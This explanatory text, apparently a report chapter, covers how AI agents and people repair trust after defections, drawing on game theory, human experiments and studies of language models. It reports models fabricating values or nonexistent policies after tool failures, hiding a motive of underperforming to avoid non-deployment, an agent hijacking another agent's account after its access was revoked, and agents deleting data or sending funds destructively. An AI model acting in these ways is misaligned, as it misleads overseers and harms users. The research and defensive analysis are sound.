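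Li and colleagues designed these failures to have no clear cause, so the results show that the answers were inconsistent but not which one was wrong. They suggest that B's accusation deserves as much suspicion as A's excuse. An auditor can ask the same model to judge the case from both sides and discount its verdict if it changes with the role.

Asking A how it usually behaves is less useful still. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would act with how they did act, and found a correlation of 0.04. The models also tended to understate their harmful behaviour.

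An agent that has made an honest error may still give a false account of it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, questions it could answer only by using a tool, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model stated a value it did not have or gave a false reason for declining, such as a nonexistent policy. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

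*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports that models may claim success even after a visible failure, so clear error messages do not always prevent false reports. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Agents could agree to attach such a statement to every delivery, so that B learns of a failure before relying on the result.

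### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a request, the researchers asked it to list, in a separate report, the instructions it should have followed, state whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A second model scored the report only for honesty. Nothing in the report affected the reward for the original answer, so a model that had cheated could earn a reward for admitting it without losing the first one.

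In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so the model failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can confess honestly more easily than it can lie convincingly, because a model that cheated can point to what it did. This may not hold for a more capable model, which could admit to a minor fault and leave out the serious one. Checking that its confession is complete could be as hard as checking the original work.

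The model more often failed to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. An honest agent may therefore not report a mistake because it doesn't know it made one, but the pattern can help B interpret a denial. If the record shows that A defected and A claims in its confession that it complied, A may have misunderstood the terms. B can draw that conclusion only if it knows that A's model was trained to confess, since an exploiter without that training would make the same claim.

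Confessions can also leave out the motive. In one test, the researchers told the model that they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. A partner needs to know the motive to tell error from exploitation.

Using confessions to set penalties could also make the confessions less honest. If B charges A for what A confesses, and A's operator trains A to earn more, A will learn to confess less. The operator should pay such penalties from its own account and keep them out of the reward used in training.

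Even without such pressure, retraining can change how often a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even with the same data and random seed, changing how the computer grouped its calculations produced large differences. An auditor therefore has to test each new version of a model, even if the previous version had a good record of admitting errors.

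### Malfunction or strategy in real incidents

Outside the laboratory, an investigator often has only a transcript and the user's description. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such material to look for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users or developers did not want. They collected 3.4 million X posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behaviour.

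Claude Opus 4.6 scored each report from 0 to 9. To reach 5, the minimum for inclusion, a report needed a transcript or screenshot, and scheming had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary malfunction. If in doubt, the model had to assume an error. In a test on 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents included scored only 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

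The clearest cases involved an agent that worked around a restriction it had evidently noticed. In one report, an operator revoked an agent's access to the messaging service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. An agent that had misunderstood its instructions would have had no reason to do that.

The method was least conclusive in the most damaging cases. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted the contents of a user's drive when told to clear a cache. Claude Code destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent a stranger about $270,000 worth of tokens after a request for a tiny fraction of that. A large loss is weak evidence of intent because, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, poor understanding of instructions or consequences could explain such cases better than a hidden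 goal.

They also advise caution when the main evidence is the model's reasoning, because a sentence about hiding something from the user may not reflect what caused the behaviour. Observed actions are better evidence. But even an agent that knowingly bypasses a restriction may only be trying to finish its task, so B still has to ask whether A gained at B's expense.

When B is unsure whether a defection was an error, it should weigh the harm of excusing an exploiter against the harm of losing an honest partner, as it does when judging from conduct alone. Assuming an error when in doubt suits researchers who want to avoid overstating a problem, but a trading partner that did so would excuse any exploiter with a plausible story.

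### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Auditing takes less work if agents report their own defections. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence by setting the fine for those who report slightly below what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent.

For example, suppose B inspects one delivery in five and deducts 15 points for each unreported defection it finds. A then loses an average of 3 points by staying silent. If B deducts 2.5 points for a reported defection, A does better to report it, and still loses more than the 2 points it gains from a deliberate defection. B no longer has to investigate the defections that A reports. An honest agent also benefits, because it loses 2.5 points for certain instead of facing a one-in-five chance of losing 15.

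The United States waives some aviation penalties in return for information through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, does not use the reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a person who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

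The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. The five-year limit stops people from relying on the waiver repeatedly. The ten-day reporting period can start when the person learned, or should have learned, of the violation. Agents need a similar provision, since an agent that misread a deadline cannot report the mistake until somebody points it out.

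A marketplace for agents could copy the separation between NASA and the FAA by having a neutral body collect the reports. That body could warn other agents about a faulty tool without naming the agent that reported it. Agents would then have less reason to hide their mistakes, much as a model in training has less reason to hide them when its confession doesn't affect the reward for its original answer.

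Excluding deliberate acts brings back the problem of proving intent. An exploiter gains nothing by admitting that a defection was deliberate, so it will report an accident, and someone has to audit the claim. Kaplow and Shavell's discount applies whatever the cause, so B can use it without reliable evidence of A's intention. A full waiver for honest errors is safer where records kept by outsiders or controlled replays can expose most false claims.

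## Resuming cooperation in stages

Once B has judged A's defection, the agents need a way back to 3 points a round. If A can transfer points, it can compensate B and both can cooperate again at once. If it can't, it can make amends with a round of penance, in which A cooperates while B defects, before both return to cooperation. A supplier might do this by delivering its next dataset for free.

After a mistaken defection, two contrite tit-for-tat players make the same moves as agents that agreed on penance in advance, but those agents can also choose how long the penance lasts.

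### How long penance should last

A deliberate defection followed by one round of penance brings A 5 points and then 0, where cooperation would have brought 3 and 3. Defecting does not pay if

5 + 0 × δ ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

A also has to be willing to do the penance. Under Farrell and Maskin's rules, the punishment starts again if the offender refuses it. If A defects during the penance, it gets 1 point instead of 0, but it then has to do the penance a round later and gets 0 instead of 3. It accepts if

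3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

B gets 5 points from the penance round and would get only 3 by cancelling it, so A cannot talk B out of it. B might want to extend the penance, but a player that defects out of turn has to do penance itself. Van Damme (1986) showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is good enough for both using only punishments of this kind, which the punisher always profits from carrying out.

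Longer penance deters A more strongly, but A is less willing to accept it. A will accept n rounds of penance only if 3δⁿ ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, it would accept up to ten rounds. At δ = 0.6, penance must last exactly two rounds, because one is too short to deter A and A would refuse three. The right length also depends on what share of defections B notices. At δ = 0.9, one round deters A only if B notices at least 74% of them, while two rounds are enough if B notices at least 39%.

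The threat to end cooperation permanently deters defection whenever δ is at least 1/2. Penance can deter it over the same range if the agents sometimes add a round at random. For example, at δ = 0.55, one round of penance with a 50% chance of a second deters A, and A would still accept it. The two punishments differ much more in how much the agents lose after an honest error. The table gives each agent's expected total at δ = 0.9, starting from the round in which A defects.

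| What follows the defection | A (offender) | B (injured) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation at once, without payment | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| One round of penance | 29.3 | 28.8 | 58.1 |
| Two rounds of penance | 26.9 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Permanent mutual defection | 14 | 9 | 23 |

One round of penance leaves B slightly below the 30 points it would have expected without the defection. Two rounds leave it slightly ahead, which gives B a small incentive to provoke slips. Compensation of 3 points covers B's loss exactly and lowers the pair's combined score less than penance does, so it is better when A can provide it.

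### Restarting with smaller deals

If B doesn't trust A enough to risk a full-sized deal, the agents can cooperate on a share s of their business and treat the rest as if both had defected. Each gets 1 + 2s points if both cooperate on that share, and B gets 1 − s if B cooperates on it but A defects.

Suppose that after A's slip, A and B cooperate on a quarter of their business, then half, then three quarters, and then all of it. At δ = 0.9, A expects 29.5 points in total and B expects 24.5. Compared with resuming at once, the pair loses about 5 points, and half of that loss falls on B. Resuming in stages is a worse punishment than penance, and both agents would gain by skipping the stages.

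Smaller deals are more useful as a test. Suppose A is either an exploiter that will defect at any stakes or an honest agent that will now cooperate, and let x be the probability that it is an exploiter. In a trial round, B expects

x(1 − s) + (1 − x)(1 + 2s) = 1 + s(2 − 3x).

This increases with s if x is below 2/3, so B should resume at full stakes unless the probability that A is an exploiter is higher than that. The threshold is high because B loses only 1 point by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. If B lost 10 points, it should start small whenever x is above 1/6. A gradual return therefore suits agents that can do a lot of damage in one round, such as one with write access to a customer database. But an exploiter that waits for the full stakes will pass the trial, so B also has to keep checking A's work for a while after the trial.

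### How AI agents regain trust

In Chen's survival game, language models adjust such checks without being given a schedule. Four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each knows one part. For the other parts, it can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to work out another part for itself, or volunteer a complete password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

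Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when its answers were wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less the other three spent on checks when they remembered earlier games than when they did not. The last two columns show the share of their checks that they aimed at the fourth agent, which would be 25% if they spread them evenly.

| Model | Checks a game, no memory | Checks a game, fourth agent always right | Aimed at fourth agent, no memory | Aimed at fourth agent, after one early failure |
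|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models cut their checking of a reliable team by about 60–85%. GPT-5.4 mini reduced it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change.

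After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly checked the agent that had failed. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake, so an honest agent can lose trust because of a teammate's error.

Trust generally took longer to recover than to form. When the fourth agent was always right, the larger models began checking it less within a few games. After an early failure, most were still checking more at the end of the eleven games than they did when the agent was always right. Sonnet was an exception, averaging 2.2 checks a game with or without the early failure. A failure could also undo trust that had already formed. When the fourth agent failed in games 4 and 5 after three correct games, Opus averaged 2.5 checks a game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet averaged 2.9 instead of 2.2.

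Failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread apart. When the fourth agent failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at it, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The models made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the difference was in which agents they checked. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at the fourth agent if that agent's two failures had followed a good start, compared with 55% if they had come at the very beginning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, and checked the agent more when it had failed after a good start.

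This reaction can be unfair to honest agents, because failures close together are more likely to share a cause. A designer can avoid this by having ordinary software set the number of checks. The software could raise the number after a defection, lower it after each clean round, and count failures with one proven cause as a single event.

Checking everything indefinitely is also risky. In games with failures, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all the Flash agents' deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered a password. But the balance between caution and delay depends on this game's payoffs, and Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model. The fourth agent also gained nothing from its wrong answers and could neither explain them nor make amends. The results therefore concern trust in a teammate's competence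 and may not carry over to a partner suspected of exploitation.

### Penance, promises and denials among people

Experiments with people have tested penance directly. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) had 225 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a chance to win $10. Each student played against a program but believed it was a person. After 5 or 15 rounds of cooperation, the program defected and either admitted it had done so on purpose or blamed the experimenter for taking the wrong card. After several more defections, it apologised and proposed a return to cooperation.

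Some students received only these words. Others also received an offer of one or two rounds in which the program would cooperate while they defected, which is the penance derived above. A third group could name its own terms. The experimenters then announced that five rounds remained, so a purely self-interested player would have defected in all of them.

| Offer with the apology | Cooperative moves in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the final round | Never cooperated in the last five rounds |
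|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.2 | 24% | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.5 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.3 | 47% | 15% |
| "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" | 1.9 | 28% | 44% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.9 | 53% | 0% |

Penance worked better than words alone, but two rounds were not significantly better than one, and neither made up for what the students had lost. Bottom and colleagues conclude that the gesture may matter more than its size. The different responses to the two open questions also suggest this. Most students ignored the first question, which seemed to make them responsible for the repair. Those who received the second asked for only about one and a half rounds of penance on average, but the researchers added that question later, with 40 new students.

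Every student received an apology, so the experiment did not test whether apologizing works better than saying nothing. The payoffs also made resuming cooperation unusually attractive, since mutual cooperation earned 3.6 points and mutual defection 0.03, while defecting on a cooperator earned only 4. In the running example, where defection is more tempting, a token penance might achieve less. Software agents that respond only to payoffs would have no reason to value a token penance, so B should choose the length of penance by the calculation above.

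An offender that wants to resume cooperating can also promise to behave better. To test this, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, gave 262 people $6 in each of seven rounds. Each person could keep the money or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18 and let the partner decide how much to return. The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

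Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third, some received a new promise, an apology, both or neither. These messages had very different effects:

- Among people the partner had not deceived, a promise raised the share who passed the money in round 3 by 58 percentage points. By round 6 the difference was only 7 points, because people who had received no promise had by then seen the partner behave well.
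- An apology alone had no significant effect in the third round or later.
- Earlier deception reduced the effect of a promise in round 3 by 51 points, which left it nearly worthless.
- Without any later message, deceived participants were still 36 points less likely to pass in round 6 than people who had suffered the same losses without being lied to.

A false claim of error could therefore do more lasting harm than the defection it was meant to excuse. But the experiment made recovery easier than it usually is, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money. An agent that nobody deals with cannot show that it has changed. Small trial deals can give it that chance, even when the deals themselves are worth little.

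Bottom and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Lindskold and others in which combining conciliatory moves, cooperative messages and measured retaliation improved relationships damaged by threats or insults. This resembles a gradual return to cooperation, though it did not involve raising the stakes step by step.

How people respond to an explanation depends on what they think went wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant whose former colleagues said she had filed an incorrect tax return. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of filing incorrectly on purpose. She either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility. An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned her competence,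 and a denial restored more when it concerned her integrity. Neither seems to have restored trust completely.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people interpret single events. People don't take one failure as proof of incompetence, because a competent person can have a bad day, but they assume that only a dishonest person cheats. An apology for cheating therefore confirms to them that the offender is dishonest. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that saying nothing is a poor response in both cases, because it neither disputes guilt nor suggests that the offender will improve.

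In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official ruling later found the accountant guilty or innocent. Trust was higher if her response had matched the ruling. But when she was guilty of deliberate misconduct, most measures of trust were hardly lower after a false denial than after an honest apology. A protocol that copied this human reaction would reward exploiters for lying, so an agent caught in a false denial should face a longer penance than one that admitted a deliberate defection.

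### Undoing the damage before work resumes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defection leaves behind only the score, but in practice it may also leave a wrong figure in a database, and later work will build on that figure even after A has done penance. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's history looks correct but the error remains. It studied one agent continuing another's task, as B does when it builds on A's work.

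An agent's record can differ from what is actually stored, even without any interference. Of 1,074 task runs that agents declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that the agent had recorded as correctly stored.

In the first experiment, an agent filled in a grid, for example by choosing the meals and venues for a weekly plan. The researchers stopped it at 319 points after it had stored a wrong value. They edited its history, left the plan unchanged, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries ended up correct.

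| Change to the history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| Rewrote the error as a correct, completed action | 44% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value, but the rewritten one made the work look finished, which may have discouraged the new agent from returning to it. This can't fully explain the loss, because most of it came from entries other than the one with the rewritten error. Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why the loss occurred.

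The second experiment used simulated everyday applications such as email. Just after an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the change or undid it, and either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. The table shows how often the next agent completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
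| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |

A false message reduced success in both cases and could also lead to duplicate actions. In tasks where the original step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51% of the time after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. If the step had been a compensation payment, A would have paid twice. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested. Part of the effect may come from the wording of the failure message, which also stated that no data had changed.

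The agents should therefore correct the data and check the data, not just the log, to confirm the correction. They should then add a note to the history and leave the original entry in place. B can forgive A's defection without deleting the record, which it will need to count A's defections later.

The note should contain the correct value. In a further test, a message that only pointed out the wrong value had no clear effect, while a note with only the correct value kept most of the benefit of the full note. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) reports that warning agents that some colleagues might be unreliable produced only modest changes, which varied between models. To recover from a colleague's failure, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, repair it and use the corrected information. A can save B much of that work by including the correct value with its explanation,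 and B should check that value before relying on it in the next deal.

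## How strategic agents exploit repair

A repair protocol treats honest agents more gently than exploiters, so an exploiter gains by appearing honest or by meeting whatever condition earns the gentler treatment. An agent that claims to be harmed can also cheat, by reporting defections that never happened. The table lists eight attacks on the protocol.

| Attack | Rule it depends on | When it pays |
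|---|---|---|
| Hide deliberate defections among errors | B tolerates defections up to an expected rate | A's true error rate is below that rate |
| Treat compensation as a price | A payment settles any defection | The payment is smaller than the gain |
| Claim that a defection was an error | Errors cost less than deliberate defections | Audits catch too few false claims |
| Blame an operator, tool or stranger | B excuses faults outside A's control | B cannot check who was at fault |
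| Choose to be careless or ill-informed | B excuses genuine errors | Slips earn A more than they cost it |
| Accuse a partner falsely | A complaint brings money or bargaining power | A failed complaint costs the accuser little |
| Defect just before leaving | Punishment comes in later rounds | A knows that the end is near |
| Return under a new name | The record belongs to a name | A new name costs less than the defection gains |

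### Using up the allowance for errors

If B knows A's true error rate, an exploitative A that knows B's limit can hide about four deliberate defections in 100 rounds, and the share of rounds in which it can do this falls as the record grows. But suppose B allows errors in 5% of rounds because that is typical, while A errs by accident in only 1%. A can then defect on purpose in about 4% of rounds indefinitely, gaining an average of 0.08 points a round while B loses 0.12.

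The evidence for this attack is mostly theoretical. Players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment had a similar opportunity, because lenient partners did not punish a first defection, but nobody seems to have exploited it.

If B cuts the allowance to 1%, an agent that defects by mistake in 5% of rounds will usually exceed the limit within 100 rounds. B could instead estimate A's error rate from tasks where A gains nothing by defecting, but A could fail some of those on purpose to raise the estimate. Deducting points for every defection, including tolerated ones, is more reliable. If B deducts 3 points each time, an honest agent with a 5% error rate loses 0.15 points a round on average, most of which it gained from the mistaken defections.

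### Treating compensation as a price

If the required compensation is less than the gain from defecting, A can defect and compensate in every round. Players did this in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' simulations when apologies required little compensation. Setting the compensation above the usual gain from defecting stops this.

Fixed compensation can still fail to deter exploitation if some rounds are more tempting than others. Suppose a defection usually gains A 2 points, but in one round in twenty A gains 8 and B loses 9. If A must give B 3 points after each defection, A can cooperate in the other nineteen rounds, defect in the valuable one and keep 5 points. B is left 6 points short, and A's record looks the same as that of an honest agent that defects by mistake in 5% of rounds and compensates B each time.

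The amount A pays B to repair a failure should therefore depend on B's loss in that round. This lets B overcharge an honest A by exaggerating the loss, but the agents can limit the exaggeration by agreeing on the value of each deal before it starts. B then has less reason to overstate the value, because A will ask for better terms before taking on the larger risk.

### Borrowers who stopped paying to qualify for help

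Random audits deter false claims of error, but they also burden honest agents, and the size of that burden depends on how accurate the audit is. Even a perfect audit can't catch an exploiter that makes its excuse true. The American mortgage company Countrywide created an opportunity to do this in 2008.

More than thirty states had sued Countrywide over deceptive lending. On 6 October the company agreed to offer easier terms to customers with subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) who were at least 60 days behind on their payments. Some would get their low introductory interest rate back for five years without having to prove their income. The announcement came almost two months before Countrywide was ready to contact borrowers, so people who were up to date had time to fall behind and qualify.

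Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, compared Countrywide's borrowers with similar borrowers at other companies, before and after the announcement. They found that Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than 0.54 percentage points, or about 10%, relative to the comparison group.

Mayer and colleagues' 2011 working paper estimated a rise of 13%. Its main analysis covered loans with a low rate for two years and a variable rate for the next 28, and counted borrowers who went straight from being up to date to missing two payments. The increase was largest among borrowers who seemed best able to pay.

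| Group or behaviour | Relative change after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Borrowers who could put five or more mortgage payments on credit cards | more than +20% |
| Borrowers who could put at most one payment on credit cards | about +12% |
| Borrowers who owed less than their home was worth | about +15% |
| Defaulting on the mortgage while keeping up with credit cards | +15.5% |
| Subprime fixed-rate loans, which could qualify | about +30% |
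| Other fixed-rate loans, which could not qualify | no increase |

General hardship would not explain this pattern, because it should also have affected credit card payments and loans that did not qualify. On an internet forum, some borrowers wrote that they had skipped payments after learning that they would not otherwise get help. The evidence is weakened by the fact that Countrywide's delinquencies were already rising faster than other companies' before the announcement. But that earlier trend was not statistically significant among borrowers with plenty of available credit or those who owed less than their home was worth.

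If the announcement raised defaults by a tenth, about one in eleven defaults in those months was a response to the offer. The other ten would have happened anyway, so most borrowers who met the condition were not exploiting it. Mayer and colleagues point out that checking each borrower's finances would reduce strategic default, but that honest borrowers could lose their homes because of the delay. They leave open whether the cost of strategic default outweighed the benefit of quick help.

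An agent marketplace would repeat Countrywide's mistake if it cancelled the debts of any agent that missed two deliveries. It could instead base relief on events the agent does not control, such as an outage that the server's owner confirms. It could also limit relief to failures that occurred before the relief was announced, though this would exclude honest agents that failed later.

### Blaming an operator, a tool or a stranger

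An agent that fails to deliver can blame its tools, its operator's instructions, or a web page whose hidden commands hijacked it. Each of these is sometimes the real cause. The operator can also claim that the agent acted alone. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists owners who disown their agents' actions among the threats to a system of agent identities, but does not measure how often this happens. Better evidence that blame is unreliable comes from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which models often changed their verdict when their role changed.

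The simplest defence is for the terms to name one account that pays B, whatever caused the failure. If a data server fails and A delivers late, A pays B 3 points and then tries to recover them from the server's owner. B does not have to investigate a company it has never dealt with, and A has a reason to choose reliable tools.

An honest agent bears the loss when it can't recover the money, which will happen often if tool providers exclude liability in their terms. It can charge a little more to cover that risk. If A's server fails in 2% of rounds and the server's owner never pays, A needs an extra 0.06 points a round.

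### Choosing to make mistakes

Carelessness is harder to deal with than a false excuse, because the resulting errors are genuine. An operator might run its agent on a cheap model, skip a check, or configure the agent not to read messages after payment. The agent then breaks agreements without deciding to.

Suppose A can run a check that cuts its slips from 20% of rounds to 5% but lowers its score by k points a round. Each slip earns A 2 extra points and loses B 3. If B excuses genuine errors, A would also lose 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 points a round by preventing slips, so it would refuse the check even if k were zero.

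If A has to pay p for every slip, it gains from running the check when

k < 0.15 × (p − 2).

If A must give B full compensation of 3 points for each slip, A runs the check when doing so lowers its score by less than 0.15 points a round. The check benefits the pair under the same condition, because each slip reduces their joint score by 1 point. With compensation of 2.5 points, A would give up no more than 0.075 points a round for the check, so it would sometimes skip a check that would benefit the pair. With compensation of 5 points, it would give up as much as 0.45, which is more than the pair loses from the slips. Full compensation therefore gives A the right incentive to be careful without anyone having to ask why it slipped, provided that B notices every slip.

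The cost falls on honest agents that cannot afford to be more reliable. An agent that makes mistakes in 20% of rounds would pay 0.6 points a round. It would still average 2.8 points after payment, far more than the 1 point from mutual defection, but only if its mistakes earn the points it needs to pay for them.

B can also look for signs that carelessness is deliberate. If errors such as billing mistakes were random and equally likely to favour either side, ten in a row would favour A only about once in a thousand times. B can also apply Ward and colleagues' test of intention to the decision to skip the check, instead of to the breach that followed. If the operator would have run the check had it been guaranteed the same profit either way, it skipped the check for the sake of that profit.

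### False accusations and the eBay feedback system

If B can collect 3 points by reporting a defection, it can falsely report one after A cooperates and earn 6 points from the round. A shared log of moves prevents this in a simple game, but B can still complain falsely about the quality of a delivery.

One defence is a deposit that B loses if its complaint fails. If a share s of false complaints succeed, the deposit must be at least 3s/(1 − s) points to make false complaints unprofitable. For example, if one false complaint in five succeeds, 0.75 points is enough. If two in five succeed, the deposit must be 2 points, and an honest victim whose chance of proving its case is below 40% does better by not complaining.

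An agent can also use an accusation as a bargaining chip. From 2004 to 2008, the auction site eBay let buyers and sellers withdraw negative ratings of each other if both agreed. This was meant to encourage traders to make amends after a bad transaction. But a seller with a deserved negative rating could give the buyer one too, then offer to withdraw both. At least one advice column recommended this.

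*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) examined 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007 in seven countries. Only 1.9% of buyers' ratings were negative, and about 16% of those later disappeared, some through procedures other than mutual withdrawal. Sellers who received a negative rating asked for mutual withdrawal in 39% of cases where they had answered with a negative rating of their own, and in 16% of cases where they had left no rating.

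However, the sellers who retaliated were less likely to get the buyer's rating withdrawn. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some angry buyers kept their own negative rating so that the seller would keep one too. The records did not show how either side had behaved in the transaction, so the researchers also built a market in the laboratory.

In a laboratory experiment, 248 people traded for 60 rounds, each time with a randomly chosen partner. The buyer decided whether to pay 100 units while the seller chose the quality of the goods. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit and was worth 3 to the buyer. After the two rated each other, a buyer who had not paid could still do so, and the seller could improve the quality. In some sessions, they could then agree to turn all negative ratings into positive ones. The table covers the markets where both sides could cheat.

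| | No withdrawal | Mutual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
| Positive first ratings for buyers who had paid | 93% | 76% |
| Positive first ratings for sellers with quality above 50% | 97% | 72% |

Allowing traders to withdraw ratings by mutual agreement was meant to help repair, but it reduced cooperation before anything had gone wrong, and honest traders received more undeserved negative ratings. *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* (2018) concludes that mutual withdrawal gives traders a reason to leave negative ratings whatever their partner has done. When payment was automatic and only buyers gave ratings, the option had no significant effect on quality.

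Letting each trader decide separately whether to withdraw the rating they had given removed most of the problem. In *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets*, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2023) ran new sessions with 192 people and used this rule in some of the sessions. Under mutual withdrawal, half of the buyers who never paid still ended up with a positive rating, compared with 11% when nobody could withdraw a rating. With separate decisions, ratings were about as accurate as without withdrawal, and the share of buyers who paid at first was 11 percentage points higher.

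Two agents that accuse each other should not be able to cancel both complaints in a single bargain. But when each complaint is decided separately, an honest agent that has made amends depends on its partner to clear its record. The partner could use this to demand extra, much as some eBay sellers complained that buyers threatened bad ratings to get more than they had paid for. A protocol can reduce this risk by having software mark the complaint as settled once the agreed payment arrives.

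### Defecting before leaving

In the last round of a relationship, A gains 2 points by defecting and has no future cooperation to lose. Some language models already defect at the end, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's ten-round games and GPT-5.6 Sol did with its final payments to the caterer.

A 3-point deposit that B returns after the last round removes A's gain and covers B's loss. If both agents know when the relationship will end, A can make the deposit just before the last round. At δ = 0.9, an honest agent loses 0.3 points by waiting one round to get it back. But if only A knows when it will leave, B needs the deposit from the start. Over ten rounds, an honest agent loses about 2 points to the delay, or two thirds of the deposit.

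Another defence is to keep an agent's name valuable after the agent leaves. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people who leave a market can sell their names. This gives them a reason to behave well to the end, because a good name sells for more. An operator could similarly pass a name on to its next agent. The drawback for honest agents is that a good record becomes weaker evidence about the agent now using it.

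### Why newcomers pay when names are cheap

An agent that can freely change its name can defect without waiting for the relationship to end, then return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick retell the story of a woman who faked an illness in an online support group. When the members threw her out, she joined other groups with new stories.

In one model, members of a large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Each round, a share α of the players leaves and an equal number arrives. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but a player can take a new name at any time.

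If names were permanent, players could sustain almost full cooperation by punishing anyone who had broken the rules in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a defector can escape punishment by taking a new one. A threat that everybody will stop cooperating after any defection would work if nobody ever made a mistake. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would soon collapse.

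Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects against it. A player who defects and returns under a new name is then treated as a newcomer again, which removes the gain from defecting.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes are possible, no other stable arrangement can do significantly better in a large population. The proof rests on two steps:

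1. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by defecting and starting again.
2. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for established players to defect on newcomers, because much of what the newcomers lose goes to somebody else.

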